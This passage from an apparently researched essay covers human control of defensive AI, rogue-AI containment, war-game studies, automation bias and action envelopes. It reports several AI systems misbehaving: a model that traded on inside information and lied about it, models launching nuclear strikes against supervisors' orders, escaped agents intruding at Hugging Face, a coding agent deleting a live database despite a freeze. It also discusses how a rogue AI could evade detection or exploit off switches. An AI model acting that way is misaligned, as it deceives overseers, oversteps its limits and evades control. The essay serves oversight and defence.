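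A slow official response could even trigger the run. A bank's AI would factor in the central bank's likely response, and if it predicted that help would arrive too late, its safest choice might be to sell immediately. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore think that keeping a person in the loop could make a crisis more likely. They propose that central banks offer loans that start automatically when market indicators cross set thresholds, and that a central bank have its own AI connected to the banks' systems. This AI would query those systems about how they would react to various measures, choose the best one, and carry it out either automatically or with a person on the loop.

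With automatic loans, officials decide before a crisis, rather than during it, who may borrow, when, and against what collateral. In one respect this gives people more control than they have now. Officials can spend months writing and testing the rules, and a parliament can object to them, which it can hardly do when a central bank arranges a rescue overnight. If the rules also cap the size and length of each loan, they work much like an action envelope.

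However, the designers have to foresee what kind of crisis they will face, and Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say that crises tend to start where supervisors are not looking. If the price that triggers cheap loans is known, a bank's AI might also find it profitable to push the price just past that point.

Letting the central bank's AI choose the measure is harder to justify. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI is least reliable in the most serious crises, because each crisis differs from those in the training data, and a central bank's AI would have the same weakness. Asking the banks' systems about their plans could reveal dangerous reactions early, if the answers were honest. But the two economists cite an experiment in which a language model told to obey securities law traded on inside information and then lied about it. They also expect central banks to depend on outside suppliers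 for their AI, and a supplier might withdraw its AI, as Anthropic had to do in June.

### Containing an AI that has escaped

A market pause works on software that isn't trying to evade it, but an AI system that had escaped human control and was trying to stay free would adapt to whatever people did. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore reserves automatic circuit breakers for accidents, and recommends that officials respond to a hostile AI in deliberate, authorised steps. They would first isolate particular machines and deploy "countermeasure AI". If that failed, they would shut down networks and data centres, and in the worst case power supplies and factories. They would have to remove the AI before restoring anything, or it could resume operating.

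The most drastic options for countering a rogue AI look weak. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread around the world.

- **Nuclear explosions in space.** These would send out electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. Each would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings might shield many of the computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
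- **Shutting down the internet.** The most practical target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It relies on 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But people need the names more than an AI does, since it could use the numbers directly.
- **Using AI against AI.** One type, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

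Vermeer judges the AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. The main difficulty is keeping them under human control. A hunter/killer AI would have to beat an opponent that operated without limits, and the limits that kept it under human control might make it lose. Even an off switch could be a weakness, because the rogue AI might find and use it. Vermeer therefore treats the switch as desirable but optional for digital vermin.

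This is the most extreme form of the fear about defensive AI, because people would be releasing a system they might not be able to recall to stop a rogue AI that they already could not recall. The conflict may not arise, since defenders could give their AI whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits, but nobody has shown that it would, and he concludes that prevention matters most.

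### Knowing whom to fight

Officials have to know what is attacking them before they can choose any of these measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 RAND exercise that tested this, in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's national security team. Four groups of 11 to 14 people played the same scenario. It began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

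The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to mobilise forces around Taiwan if China had attacked, but they needed China's help to shut down networks quickly if the attacker was a rogue AI. Had they acted fast and wrongly blamed China, they could have started a war with the country whose help they needed most. The July intrusion at Hugging Face shows that confusion about who is responsible is realistic, as even OpenAI did not know at the time that its own agents had done it.

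The players looked for measures that would work regardless of who the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might have been compromised. They also wanted the ability to shut down particular systems instead of all of them, backups for critical infrastructure, and a plan written before the crisis. Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to reveal what officials would lack. Four two-hour sessions are useful for that, but they are not enough to predict what a real government would do.

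Officials would also need to decide when an incident had become an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for this in AI companies' safety frameworks. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise* about how outsiders might notice an escaped AI agent. The most reliable technical sign they found is traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that relied on such a model would have to contact one of these companies each time it reasoned. That sign disappears if the agent runs a model on its own machines. Bollinger and colleagues also found that as agents prove useful, people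 check them less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to, so watching the people as well as the AI might give an early warning.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chatham House, a London policy institute, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks involving AI.

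The simplest preparations may do the most for human control. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry about AI agents that states build to attack power and water systems. A state might set one to retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders. If such an agent escaped and copied itself widely, defenders would have to find every copy. Dubber and Lazar recommend defensive AI that spots unusual behaviour, lures the agents into traps and feeds them corrupted data. They also want operators to be able to run water and energy systems by hand, and to keep paper records and other backups that no software can reach.

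Manual backups can also make officials more willing to use their authority to shut systems down. An official who knows that cutting off a region's networks would stop its water supply may hesitate too long. If local staff can run the pumps by hand, the official can act sooner and on weaker evidence, because a mistaken shutdown would do less harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* makes the same argument about food, medicine and power, and adds that an AI planning a takeover might be deterred if it expected people to carry out the shutdown.

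### Language models in war games

Researchers have also had language models make decisions in simulated crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of imaginary countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025 Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models. Some models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

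In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave way to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

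Payne did not run the same games with people, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95%. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared older GPT models with teams drawn from more than 100 national security experts, using an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts made broadly similar choices but differed on particular actions. The models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their choices.

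These results do not give the probability that an AI system would start a war. In Payne's games, the same three models played each other repeatedly under one set of rules, which included nuclear weapons as an option. A model may also treat the game as fiction, and many of the stories and strategy books in its training data are about crises that escalate. Human players also know that nobody will die, but they can draw on a lifetime of experience with real consequences. A real government would probably ask a model for advice before letting one give orders.

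Simulated crises are more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a model ignores a supervisor's order in a simulation, that is a good reason not to give it command of anything. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence that the model can be trusted with command. If a model would launch a disastrous strike in one of every 1,000 crises, a tester who ran 21 simulations would have only a 2% chance of seeing it.

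GPT-5.2's reaction to deadlines is probably the most important finding for crisis response. Militaries would want AI mainly for decisions that people cannot make in time. If a model behaves differently under time pressure, tests without a deadline provide little evidence of how it would behave in the situations that justified using it.

### Whether rivals could keep people in command

Generals and ministers could lose control of their forces even if no model disobeys them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, names gradual disempowerment as a military risk. Each time a faster system replaces a person, the operation becomes harder for the remaining people to follow. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of an AI that monitors hospital reports and wastewater for signs of an outbreak.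 Such a system could save many lives, but if it displaced the varied experts that reliable monitoring needs, a country would depend on a single system to warn it.

Fujimoto and Benz propose that rival states insist on human control of one another's weapons. A state could want this even if it doesn't trust the other side's officers, because it has reason to fear a machine that pursues military objectives without compassion, and because it needs someone to talk to after an accident. If an AI-controlled drone sinks a ship by mistake, the government that deployed the drone will struggle to explain what went wrong or promise that it won't happen again, and the other side may take the attack for an act of war.

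Checking such an agreement would be difficult. Under a 1987 arms treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, but no instrument can measure human control. A state could prove an officer's formal authority by showing inspectors the officer's button, even if the officer had neither the time nor the information to use that authority. Inspectors would learn more by watching how officers responded to false alarms in an exercise, but few armed forces would let a rival see how long their decisions take.

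The record of arms control is mixed as well. Fujimoto and Benz believe it reduced the danger of nuclear war, but they acknowledge that states never agreed on a way to verify the ban on biological weapons, and that the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026. They suggest "confidence-building measures" as a possible first step, in which states tell one another more about their military AI without accepting limits on it.

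On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the text requires only that a person be able to intervene, a state could comply by giving an operator one minute to do so, as the Patriot crew had in 2003.

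## Experiments and surveys on supervision and skill

An operator with one minute to intervene still has to notice that something is wrong and know what to do about it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation undermines both abilities. Engineers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person struggles to watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need operators to intervene least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

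Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that people watch automation least carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. People miss problems that the machine fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. Both experts and novices make these errors, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them. In a 1993 experiment, people monitoring an automated system caught about a third of its failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability varied.

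If these findings apply to defensive AI, security analysts will supervise a system poorly when it is usually right and gradually become less able to work without it.

### Security analysts and an AI that is usually right

The best evidence on security staff comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails to judge. One group worked without the agent. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. The third saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it.

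The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue. One was a malicious email labelled safe, with a plausible false explanation, and the other was a harmless email labelled malicious. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that a "malicious" verdict was right about 80% of the time and a "not malicious" verdict about 95%.

Those analysts missed the malicious email labelled safe 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. Both groups misjudged the harmless email labelled malicious about equally often (54% and 48%, not a significant difference). Analysts therefore kept checking the agent's alarms but were less careful when it labelled an email safe, where accepting a mistake is more dangerous.

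Their trust was still mostly reasonable. Bono's error rates imply the following averages for 20 emails that the agent labelled safe, one of them malicious:

| | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the AI | 0.17 | 6.7 |
| Analysts who saw its verdicts | 0.46 | 2.7 |
| The AI alone | 1 | 0 |

Analysts with the AI made fewer mistakes in total than analysts without it, and they missed fewer malicious emails than the AI alone would have. The best arrangement depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm.

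Bono recommends that analysts look only at emails the agent flags, because they will probably agree with its "safe" verdicts anyway. With this arrangement, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or about three times as many under more pessimistic assumptions. But they had still caught 54% of the planted misses. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 12% of them malicious, and the agent misses a fifth of those. It would dismiss 24 malicious emails, and analysts who checked everything it dismissed would find about 13 of them. This would take about 26 hours at the trial's pace of just under two minutes an email. (The published table gives these times in seconds, but they make sense only as minutes.)

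A company might reasonably decide that 26 hours is too much, but it would then no longer be supervising the agent's "safe" verdicts, where supervision had already weakened most.

The trial has several limits. Microsoft was testing its own product. Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the 46% comes from 56 answers. The planted misses were emails that the agent had originally judged correctly, so analysts might catch fewer of its real mistakes. The unaided group saw the emails in random order, which could explain part of the difference. The task took about an hour, too short to show how months of good results might build trust. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), an experiment on how an AI should explain its alerts, was even smaller, with 24 participants who judged 16 alerts each.

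Evidence from programmers is mixed. Jha and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident in it. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program with or without AI help. The AI users introduced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. Both experiments used assistants that are now several generations old, so they provide little evidence about the quality of code written with current ones. The overconfidence may well persist, because it depends on the programmer.

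### When a person adds something

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

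People and AI can also do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

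Combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, probably because they could tell when to overrule it. Keeping a person in the loop therefore does not guarantee better decisions. If AI becomes better than analysts at judging alerts, their corrections may start to do more harm than good, unless they have information the AI lacks, such as that the hospital is moving its servers that night.

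### Losing a skill

Doctors provide the most direct evidence on whether people can still work without AI after using it. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

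The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or something else may have changed between the two periods.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

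| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The Norwegian study's confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The AI also gave those doctors no measurable benefit while they used it, so they may never have come to rely on it. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Together, the studies make some skill loss plausible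 but leave its size and frequency uncertain.

Some skills also last better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots were rusty but mostly competent at handling the controls and scanning the instruments. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. A security analyst might similarly remember how to disconnect a server long after losing the habit of working out which server an intruder has reached.

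### Never gaining it

Someone who uses AI from the start may never learn the skill. Two Anthropic researchers, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on finding and fixing errors, a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

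Quiz scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. Those who asked it for explanations generally scored well, and those who let it write the code scored badly. However, participants chose their own approach, and the keener learners may have asked more questions. The quiz also came right after a single session, so it cannot show whether the gap would last.

AI can also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six doctors and found that training with AI had improved it. The sample is very small, but the difference between the two kinds of AI may still be important. The colonoscopy system points to a spot that the trainee has to examine and judge, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole task.

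An experienced analyst who has lost a skill may notice its absence and can often recover it with practice. An analyst who never learned the skill has no earlier standard to compare with, and neither does an employer who measures only the analyst's performance with AI. A before-and-after study like the Polish one would not detect this problem.

Security teams could be especially exposed to skill loss because AI takes over the work that beginners learn from. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes the security centre of a large university, where 10 to 20 student analysts review alerts, gather evidence and decide what to pass on. This work requires both formal procedures and knowledge of the university's systems and users. The researchers spent about 14 months there building and testing an AI companion for the analysts. Such a tool could teach students faster if it explains its reasoning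 and leaves the decisions to them, but they may never learn how the university's systems and users behave if it closes the alerts for them.

The effect on an organisation would be slow at first. If a team of 20 replaced its two longest-serving members each year with people who had only ever worked with AI, a drill might still go well after four years, because 12 people could work without AI. After ten years, nobody could. Bainbridge saw the same danger in 1983, when the first automated plants still relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand.

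### What keeps people attentive and skilled

Making people decide before they see an AI's answer reduces overreliance on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar measures on 199 people using a simulated AI to plan healthier meals. The measures reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but people liked them less. They also take time. An analyst who judges every email first loses much of the benefit of having an AI, and nobody can do this for actions that happen too fast for a person to judge. A team could do it for a random sample of cases and for the few decisions that could cause serious damage.

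Planted errors also counter a different weakness, people's tendency to overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Airports project images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage for this reason. If a defensive AI made a serious mistake once in 1,000 decisions, planting one in every 50 decisions would give its reviewers 21 times as many to find.

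Planted errors also measure how well people are supervising. Ten analysts who each received one a week would produce about 43 results in a month, enough to tell a miss rate of 46% from one of 17%. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or analysts will learn to tell them apart.

Regular work without the machine may help with both attention and skill. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people were better at catching a computer's failures after they had briefly done its task manually and handed it back. Nobody has established how much unaided practice a security analyst needs. The pilots' results suggest that this practice should include working out what is happening from incomplete information as well as carrying out a familiar procedure.

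### What surveys can add

Experiments on individuals last hours or months, so researchers have asked experts about the longer term. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 AI specialists from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before the incidents of 2026, and 214 people completed all three.

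The specialists rated 24 risks over five years, each covering only the areas they knew. Of these specialists, 127 counted "loss of human agency and autonomy" among their areas of expertise. This risk covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. Either might leave people feeling disempowered or mentally weakened.

The panel gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. It put only five risks above 10%, and loss of agency was not among them, so its figure lies between 5% and 10%. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

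The specialists disagreed sharply in their comments. One held users mainly responsible and wanted them to learn to delegate more carefully. Another blamed developers, whose designs determine how much autonomy people keep. A third feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and be unable to "just turn it off".

These ratings are weak evidence in either direction, and they record what well-informed people fear rather than what is happening. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also note that sudden harms are easier to picture on their scale than gradual ones. A related risk, overreliance on AI, ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts could name their three greatest concerns.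 Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* also collected expectations rather than measuring effects. The more than 300 technology experts it surveyed expected AI to have mostly negative effects by 2035 on nine of 12 human traits, including people's sense of agency.

Surveys tend to measure whether security teams use AI, and much less often what the teams let it do on its own. ISC2, a professional association, found in 2025 that 30% of 436 security professionals worked in teams that had adopted AI security tools, and another 42% in teams that were exploring or testing them. The first group could include teams whose AI summarises reports as well as teams whose AI disconnects servers.

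Surveys by companies that sell these tools are even less reliable, and the results depend on who answers. In a 2025 survey by the security company Exabeam, 71% of executives said that AI had greatly improved their teams' productivity, but only 22% of analysts agreed. Asking analysts about the four signs of human influence, such as when they last worked a shift without the AI, would be more useful.

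### From individuals to societies

Individual skill loss does not by itself mean a society is losing control, any more than dependence on the power grid does. A society needs enough people with each important skill, in the right places and with the authority to use it. If the Polish result is correct, a health service could respond by scheduling regular colonoscopies without AI, and the doctors who noticed the problem could still tell whether this worked.

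AI could make skill loss harder to contain than earlier technologies did if many professions adopted it at once and nobody kept a reserve of people who could work without it. An outage or a faulty update at one supplier might then expose the loss in hundreds of organisations on the same day. The loss would also matter more if it reached the people who set the AI's goals and test its work, because they would have to notice that everyone else was losing their skills. The experiments did not measure these effects. They tested small groups, usually on one task, while plenty of skilled colleagues remained elsewhere.

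Even analysts who kept all their skills could lose influence if their employer no longer needed them, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim, that an organisation can keep a person in charge of its defensive AI and still lose effective control because that person accepts the AI's reassurances or no longer knows how to replace it.

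## Ways to keep defensive AI under human control

People can lose control of a defensive AI because it acts before they can judge what it is doing, or because they cannot manage without it. Limiting what the AI may do without approval gives people time to judge its actions, and fallbacks make them less dependent on it. Safer software helps with both problems because it leaves less to defend.

### How an action envelope works

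In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem moves the human decision to before the attack. A security team following this proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. A named owner, who answers for the system, lists the actions the machine may take alone, such as blocking an internet address.
2. The owner sets limits on each action. A block might expire after an hour, for example, and the machine might make no more than 50 an hour.
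3. Engineers check that they can undo each action soon enough for a mistake to be tolerable.
4. During an attack, the machine takes these actions at machine speed while someone watches and can stop it.
5. Any other action waits for approval. If it cannot wait, the machine may not take it.
6. Afterwards, people check a sample of what the machine did. Only the owner can change the limits, and the change goes on record under the owner's name.

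Only actions outside the envelope have to wait for approval. At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, an attacker would take 80 more actions during a 20-minute wait.

A 2025 accident shows why the envelope depends on being able to undo mistakes. By Ghanem's account, an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite its user's freeze on changes, but a saved copy of the data survived. The company behind the agent then separated test data from live data, made restoring data easier, and added a mode that lets the agent plan but not act.

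### Which actions belong inside it

Ghanem sorts actions into five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual | Supplies information at most | Carry out the action |
| 1. Advisory | Recommends an action | Decide, then carry it out |
| 2. Approved autonomy | Carries out an action once someone approves it | Form their own view, then approve or refuse |
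| 3. Bounded autonomy | Acts within an envelope | Set the limits, watch, and stop it if necessary |
| 4. Full autonomy | Acts alone | Learn of the action afterwards, if at all |

Five criteria determine the highest level an action may have. The table applies them to two ways of containing an intrusion: disconnecting one office laptop and shutting down a hospital's whole network.

| Criterion | Office laptop | Hospital network |
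|---|---|---|
| Consequence: how much harm would a mistake do? | One person loses an hour's work | Staff lose access to records, test results and drug orders |
| Reversibility: can people undo it quickly? | Yes, within minutes | They can reconnect computers but cannot undo delayed treatment |
| Time-criticality: is there too little time for a competent review? | Often | Sometimes |
| Verifiability: can something independent of the AI check the decision? | Partly, from network records | Partly, from network records |
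| Adversarial exposure: can an attacker influence what the AI sees? | Yes | Yes, and the attacker may want a shutdown |

The AI should disconnect the laptop immediately (level 3), because waiting helps the attacker and a mistaken disconnection does little harm. A person should decide whether to disconnect the hospital network (level 2).

Two parts of Ghanem's scheme conflict on whether a machine may shut down a hospital when ransomware would reach every computer before anyone could review the evidence. The rule for assigning levels allows level 3 when time is short and an action is either reversible or independently checkable. Taken literally, it would allow the shutdown if a separate tool confirmed the attack. But the definition of level 3 covers only reversible actions with limited consequences, which rules out the shutdown. A hospital should follow the stricter definition, since a false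 alarm could harm patients.

The hospital would then need a milder step that the AI can take in those few minutes. Engineers could divide the network in advance, so that the AI can cut off the billing office without disconnecting the wards. This takes money and planning, but it replaces a single irreversible decision with several that can be undone.

The envelope also needs a cap on the total number of actions, because disconnecting 1,000 laptops does far more damage than disconnecting one. An attacker who learned the cap could try to compromise more laptops than the AI is allowed to disconnect, which is a good reason to have someone on call who can raise the cap.

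Ghanem has not tested this scheme. One prediction is that when a machine takes very many actions, people who check a sample of them will catch more errors than people who approve each one. An experiment could have analysts do both tasks as the number of actions increases. It should also measure the harm done before anyone finds an error, because people checking a sample find mistakes only after the machine has made them.

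### What stays with people

Ghanem argues that even with good limits and independent checks, three tasks must stay with people: deciding what the system is for, answering for its results, and ordering a halt. None of these involves approving individual actions.

Software can check whether a program meets its specification, but not whether the specification describes what people want. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in four allied countries, gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which might turn off security updates to avoid restarting it. Only the people the system serves can decide whether safety matters more than uninterrupted service.

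Current law and governance standards keep accountability with people, though Ghanem accepts that a country could choose differently. People who expect to have to explain a decision tend to make it more carefully, but only if they have the time, information and skill to influence it. Naming an owner who lacks these only gives others someone to blame.

The mechanism for halting a defensive AI has to work independently of the AI, because an attacker who has corrupted the model may also have corrupted every check that relies on it. A simple, separate program could trigger the halt automatically, but someone would still have to set its thresholds and decide whether to trust it.

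This division of work is sensible, though a person could hold all three tasks and have little effective control. Ghanem would let a machine draft a specification as long as a person decides on it, but signing the draft changes little if the owner cannot follow it. Approving each action without reading it also changes little. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer approves 1,000 of its actions in a row, about 50 of them are probably errors.

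### Limits borrowed from self-driving cars

The makers of a self-driving car define the conditions in which it may drive itself, such as roads, weather and speeds. These conditions are called its operational design domain. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts this idea to cyber defence. An organisation would declare which equipment its AI may act on, when it may act, how sensitive the nearby data may be, and which responses it may use.

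In one example, the AI is allowed to raise alerts, slow traffic, or isolate a single computer that isn't running live services. It is not allowed to cancel the logins of an entire organisation. If it has no up-to-date information on whether engineers are doing maintenance, it can only advise. The organisation can also agree in advance that the AI is temporarily allowed to do more after a severe and well-supported ransomware alert, such as isolating a live server.

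Kang and colleagues add four engineering requirements:

- **Logging:** The system stores records where the AI cannot alter them, so that investigators can reconstruct each decision.
- **Human intervention:** A qualified person can understand an action and override it in time, and two people must approve the most serious ones.
- **Rollback:** Staff rehearse undoing the AI's actions. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the AI loses its authority to act alone until a retest succeeds.
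- **Safe state:** An operator can halt the AI through at least two independent channels, which leaves it with as few powers as possible.

Human intervention becomes a probability that an organisation can estimate from its records. If a qualified person managed to override the AI in time in 30 of 40 drills, the estimate is 0.75. This probability feeds into a score for how far the organisation is accountable for an action:

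score = α × (1 if the action was outside the authorised scope, otherwise 0) + β × (1 − probability of timely intervention) + γ × (1 if the organisation broke a safe-harbour condition, otherwise 0)

Policymakers would choose the weights α, β and γ. If all three were 1, an action outside the scope with a 0.75 chance of intervention would score 1.25, and the same action inside the scope would score 0.25. The formula gives an organisation a reason to keep people able to intervene, but it does not calculate damages.

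A legal safe harbour usually protects those who meet set conditions from liability. Under the weaker version in SecODD, meeting seven conditions would be evidence of due care, but Kang and colleagues say it would not bring automatic legal immunity. The conditions include independent testing, prompt safety updates, and incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

The evaluation of SecODD worked through two imagined accidents on paper. In one, an AI mistakes an approved file transfer for ransomware and disconnects a server that customers need. The action passes the audit on logging, human intervention and rollback, and fails only on scope, because the limits did not account for the transfer.

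In the other case, clocks drift during maintenance and employees' time-based login codes stop working. The AI mistakes the failed logins for an attack and locks out the whole organisation before the matter reaches a person. SecODD proposes removing that power from the AI and requiring two people to approve such a step.

The exercise suggests that investigators could use SecODD to work out who failed to do what. It does not test whether real staff would step in quickly enough, whether rollback would work during an attack, or how much the limits would slow a defence. Kang and colleagues assumed the facts of both cases and did not study a working security team. The file-transfer case also shows that an action can cause harm even with a quick rollback, since customers still lost the service.

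### Pressure to widen the limits

Competition could widen every envelope until it barely restricts the AI. Ghanem expects organisations to cope with growing volumes of work by widening envelopes, and leaves them to define how much harm is "low". Suppose a team lets its AI isolate ten computers an hour and raises this cap by 10% every quarter. After five years the cap would be 67, though no single increase looked important. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same competitive pressure on companies that recognise a danger but go ahead because they expect their rivals to.

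Recording who approved each change would reveal the drift but not stop it. Expiry dates would do more to limit it, because the AI's powers would shrink unless someone renewed them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expiry dates when one agent delegates powers to another, and the same rule could apply to envelopes. SecODD's rule that a failed rehearsal suspends the AI's authority also favours narrower limits. But an owner under enough pressure could renew everything automatically or make the rehearsals easier.

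Limits set by an outside regulator are harder for a hospital to loosen than its own. A regulator could set the same maximum limits on defensive AI for every hospital, so that none could save money by dropping its safeguards. Hospitals might readily accept this, since they have little to gain from each other's failures. But the limits would not bind attackers, and if attacks became faster, every hospital might ask for wider limits at once.

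Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that states share standards, evaluation practices and incident reports, which works only if the relevant countries take part and apply them. Countries could use these measures to find out whether envelopes were widening everywhere, but could not easily use them to prove that a rival's military still had people in effective control.

Slower AI development would give people time to test the limits they set. With each new model, an organisation has to measure again how often an AI and its checker fail together (ρ). If that takes six weeks and a supplier releases a new model every month, the next model arrives before testing is finished. With a new model every six months, the organisation would have reliable results for more than four months.

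### Keeping alternatives ready

Being able to halt an AI is of little use to a hospital that cannot operate without it. Several measures keep alternatives available, and each protects against a different kind of loss.

| Measure | What it protects against | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
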